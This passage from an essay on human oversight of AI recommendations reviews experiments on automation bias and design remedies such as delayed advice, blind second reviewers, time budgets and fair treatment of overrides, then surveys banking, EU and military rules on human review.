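Software can also make people think before they see what the model recommends. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose low-carbohydrate replacements for ingredients in meals, with advice from a simulated AI. One version showed the advice only after people had given their own answer, another after a 30-second wait, and a third only on request. People using these versions followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately, but they still followed some of it. They tended to dislike the versions that worked best. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

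In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested the first method on 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it, though they were no slower. Committing to an answer may therefore make people more stubborn without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

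Hiding the score would not be enough in a fraud queue, because the alert itself shows that the model flagged the payment as suspicious. The bank would also have to mix in payments that the model had passed. In the earlier example of a bank with 4,800 alerts a day, a 30-second wait on each would take up 40 hours of staff time a day, so the bank might reserve the wait for large payments.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

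Explaining an AI's answer can help people find a mistake, but it can also make the mistake more persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people classify product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

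*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced their reliance on wrong advice when the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice much easier to check. This fits the rule that checking is worthwhile when its expected benefit outweighs the effort, because a good explanation reduces that effort.

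The explanation that a vehicle "has the shape of a launcher" gives a targeting officer nothing to check. If the system showed last week's images of the same vehicle next to its recommendation, the officer could spot the water pipes in a few seconds. After Minab, Palantir added similar functions to Maven that flag inconsistent intelligence.

### Adding a second person

Many organisations respond to errors by requiring a second signature. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) tested whether a second person helps in *Automation Bias and Errors*, in which students flew a simulated aircraft alone or in pairs. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation had not flagged (omission errors) and to follow its wrong instructions (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

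A second person may add little, partly because each expects the other to check. Suppose one analyst at a bank, working alone, catches 70% of errors. Two analysts who each kept up that standard and made unrelated mistakes would together catch 91%. But if each relaxed and caught only 45%, they would together catch about 70%, and the bank would be paying two analysts to catch as many errors as one working alone.

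People may relax in the same way when their partner is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had 42 people search images of circuit boards for defects. Half of them believed that a robot had already inspected the boards. They found an average of 3.3 of the five defects the robot had missed, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups examined about as much of each board for about as long, so the group working with the robot seems to have looked without paying full attention. An employer could not detect this kind of inattention from a log of which screens an analyst opened.

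A second reviewer should therefore work blind, as in a random re-check, and preferably use different evidence. Replacing the second person with another model does not guarantee independence either. Tan cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models, even among accurate models from different companies.

### Enough time for the job

None of these methods will work if staff have no time to use them. Suppose the bank has 12 analysts who each spend six hours a day on its 4,800 daily alerts. They have 54 seconds per alert. If a proper check takes two minutes, they can check only 2,160 a day, or 45% of the alerts.

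The bank could hire more analysts, or decide openly which alerts will go unreviewed. It could prioritise the alerts where a minute of checking is likely to save the most money, and check a random sample of the rest. The unreviewed alerts would follow a fixed rule, such as holding the payment until the customer confirms it. This is safer than glancing at every alert for 54 seconds and telling managers that a person has reviewed it.

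Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for mistakes the AI tended to make or to focus on borderline cases. Some also chose answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which may help people stay motivated but is a poor way to find errors.

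Faas and colleagues draw on a theory by Sterz and colleagues, which holds that an overseer must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of their own conduct (not exhausted, for example), and want to do the job properly. More time mainly helps overseers recognise problems and stay in control of their conduct. It does little for an analyst who finds the work pointless or who needs a manager's approval to stop a payment.

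### Authority and the cost of disagreeing

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when software narrows people's choices. They had 274 people monitor a delivery drone through ten emergencies. A simulated AI left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions. These included the right action in the first nine emergencies, but in the tenth, every action led to a crash.

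People with only one action available made better and faster decisions, but felt less responsible for the drone's crash. Their decisions improved because the AI had already removed every wrong action. People could also reject all the actions, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, perhaps because rejecting them could not save the drone. With two or more actions available, the number of actions made no detectable difference to accuracy or to how responsible people felt. An organisation that wants an officer to feel responsible should therefore provide a realistic alternative to approval, such as delaying a strike and requesting new images.

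People may check better when they feel responsible. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation-related errors when they had to account for their accuracy or overall performance. But accountability can have the opposite effect if an organisation punishes mistaken overrides more heavily than mistaken approvals.

Let q be the chance, in an analyst's judgement, that the model is wrong. Let V be the personal cost of overriding a correct output, and F the personal cost of following a wrong one. An analyst who considers only these costs will override the model when

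q > V / (V + F)

If a mistaken override damages the analyst's appraisal four times as much as a mistaken approval, the analyst will override only when at least 80% sure. The bank would want a much lower threshold. In the earlier invented example, an error on a normal transaction cost $20 and one on a hostile transaction cost $5,000. On those figures alone, the bank would want the analyst to stop a payment if the chance of fraud was above 0.4%.

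Managers should judge each override by the evidence the analyst had at the time. Removing every penalty for overrides would let analysts block payments on a whim. If an analyst stops a payment because the customer's address changed that morning, the decision is justified even if the customer had simply moved house. Managers should also review a sample of approvals by the same standard, because otherwise agreeing with the model will still be the safer choice for the analyst.

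### Organisations that distrust a quiet record

Aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power stations do dangerous work every day, usually without a serious accident. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying how they manage this, and called them high-reliability organisations.

Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, argued that high-reliability organisations share certain habits. The most relevant here is a "preoccupation with failure", which means that staff treat a small anomaly as a possible sign of a larger fault and worry that a long quiet period may be making them careless. They are also reluctant to accept simple explanations, and they let the person who knows most about a problem deal with it, regardless of rank.

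A seaman on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* once reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship diverted its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, his superiors commended him at a ceremony on deck, which showed the rest of the crew that they could safely report their own mistakes, even when doing so disrupted the whole operation.

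A fraud manager with the same habits would be suspicious if nobody found a missed fraud all quarter. The manager might ask whether the bank had checked fewer payments, whether customers' complaints were still reaching the team, and whether a test with planted frauds would also show none missed.

But the theory's evidence has a similar weakness. Researchers chose many of these organisations because they had few accidents, and such a record can mislead a complacent manager. Researchers cannot tell whether the habits caused the good records unless they compare these organisations with similar ones that had many accidents. The theory is also hard to refute, because its supporters can say after any accident that the organisation had stopped being highly reliable.

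In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found that the United States had a history of dangerous near misses with its nuclear weapons, although it had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. He also found that organisational politics had limited what the armed forces learned from the near misses. His findings favoured the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that serious accidents are eventually inevitable in some complex systems.

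Researchers could test the theory by rating fraud teams on these habits, then planting the same errors in each team's work. If teams preoccupied with failure caught no more errors than other teams with the same workload and experience, that would be evidence against the theory. Until someone runs such a test, a bank has more reason to copy individual practices, such as rewarding people who report their own mistakes, than to assume the whole theory is right.

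### Rules for banks

American supervisors made "effective challenge" a central part of their guidance on models in 2011, in a letter known as SR 11-7. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued with two other agencies, replaced that letter on 17 April 2026. Effective challenge still means critical review by objective experts who can get a model changed. The reviewers now need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation, whereas the Federal Reserve listed the requirements in 2011 as "incentives, competence, and influence". The new guidance mentions incentives under conflicts of interest, for example between the people who build models and those who validate them.

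The guidance bases scrutiny on a model's complexity, the quality of its data and how much depends on its output. It also warns that even an accurate model can be very risky if a bank misuses it. A good track record alone is therefore not a reason to stop challenging a model.

But the guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional machine-learning models, such as those that score loans and payments, but excludes generative AI and AI agents. It also excludes rule-based software that does not rely on statistical, economic or financial theory, so it probably would not have covered Knight Capital's router. Effective challenge applies to the review of a whole model, so it does not determine how long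 an analyst should spend on an alert.

One of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), came closer to addressing that question in a framework for its examiners, published on 4 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or halt an action, and large numbers of approvals may undermine oversight. These conditions closely resemble those Sterz and colleagues proposed. But the framework focuses on generative AI and agents, though analysts who review an ordinary fraud model can be just as overloaded. It creates no new requirements, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that it mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do.

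The British equivalent is the Bank of England's *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024 and which the Prudential Regulation Authority has since updated. The original covered every model that informs a business decision, whatever its technology, including models from outside suppliers. According to JD Supra, it applied to firms that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. One of its principles was that independent validation should provide effective challenge.

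In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants called SS1/23 pragmatic but said that validating complex AI by understanding a model's inner workings was no longer realistic. They wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring what the whole system does. This would help only if the tests included errors and attacks that rarely appear in everyday results.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has asked firms to make human oversight more than a box-ticking exercise. The FCA's October 2026 review found that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who could challenge the tools' decisions, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The FCA proposed no new rules in that review. But firms will have to report serious AI failures and near misses to the FCA, as they already do with other major incidents, according to The Legal 500's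 *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Supervisors could then learn of errors that caused no loss, if staff notice them.

### A law that names automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware that they may rely too much on the output, which the Act calls "automation bias". Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

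In 2026 the EU postponed these duties, which will now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 and to AI in some regulated products from 2 August 2028. They do not cover fraud detection or purely military systems, so Article 14 will benefit loan officers but probably not fraud analysts or targeting officers.

Making people aware of the bias may also not be enough. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, participants who were only warned that the software could fail checked it less than those who had seen it fail. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act puts too much emphasis on suppliers making people aware of the bias, and too little on the design and working conditions that cause it. They also question how a regulator could enforce a duty to enable awareness. Even if a supplier displayed a warning on every screen, a lender could still give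 each loan officer only 20 seconds per application.

For some systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the Act also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate checks are important because a second person helped so little in the flight simulator. But two people who compare the same blurred photograph could still make the same mistake.

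### Rules for armed forces

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department must test these weapons realistically and train their operators. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show clearly what the system is doing. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

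The directive does not define an appropriate level of judgement, so an officer might have a minute to decide in one situation and an hour in another. It also exempts some defensive weapons from the senior review if people supervise them and they protect a base or vehicle from sudden attack. An air-defence system with an automatic mode like Patriot's might qualify. The directive governs weapons, so it is unclear how far it applies to separate planning software that only recommends targets. Even where it does apply, it sets no minimum time or evidence for approving a target.

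Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), is broader, covering the Ministry of Defence's use of AI from weapons to office software. It requires teams to manage ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life, and makes senior officers in each main part of the ministry responsible for this. British policy on weapons calls for "context-appropriate human involvement". As with the American phrase, the people who run each project must decide what that means, and outsiders can rarely see how they decided. Neither document sets the share of a system's errors that officers should be able to catch.

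### Can people do what the rules demand?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly cannot provide this oversight, because they cannot reliably judge an algorithm's advice or correct its mistakes. A policy that assumes they can may do harm by letting an agency adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person will make the final decision, and by letting the agency and its supplier blame that person when something goes wrong.

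The experiments support much of the first part of this argument, since people often followed wrong advice despite having evidence against it. But oversight did not always fail. Cadets kept most of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and lenders with a slider improved on their platform's model. The second part, about how institutions behave, is harder to test because a researcher would need to know whether an agency would have rejected the algorithm if it could not have promised human review.

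An organisation can test oversight before relying on it, as Green himself proposes. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its planned oversight works, before it could go ahead. The public could then review the decision.

Suppose a bank decides that loan officers must catch at least 60% of a new model's serious errors. It plants 200 errors in realistic applications and gives the officers their normal workload. They would need to catch at least 132 for the bank to conclude with 95% confidence that their true rate is above 60%. The bank should also count how many of the model's correct decisions the officers change to wrong ones, and compare their results with those of the model alone and of officers working without it. If officers with the model do no better than the model alone, the bank cannot use their review as a reason to accept the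 model's flaws.

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses why it is hard to test whether human oversight works. Checklists are cheap but may miss ineffective oversight, while realistic experiments are expensive and their results may apply only to one setting. It is also unclear when an organisation should repeat the tests, since a software update or a doubled workload could invalidate an earlier pass.

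An early test can also miss complacency, which may take months of good results to develop. Officers new to a model might catch 140 of the 200 errors and pass, then catch far fewer a year later. The bank would have to repeat the test during normal work, with the same 60% standard, and be prepared to withdraw the model if its officers failed.
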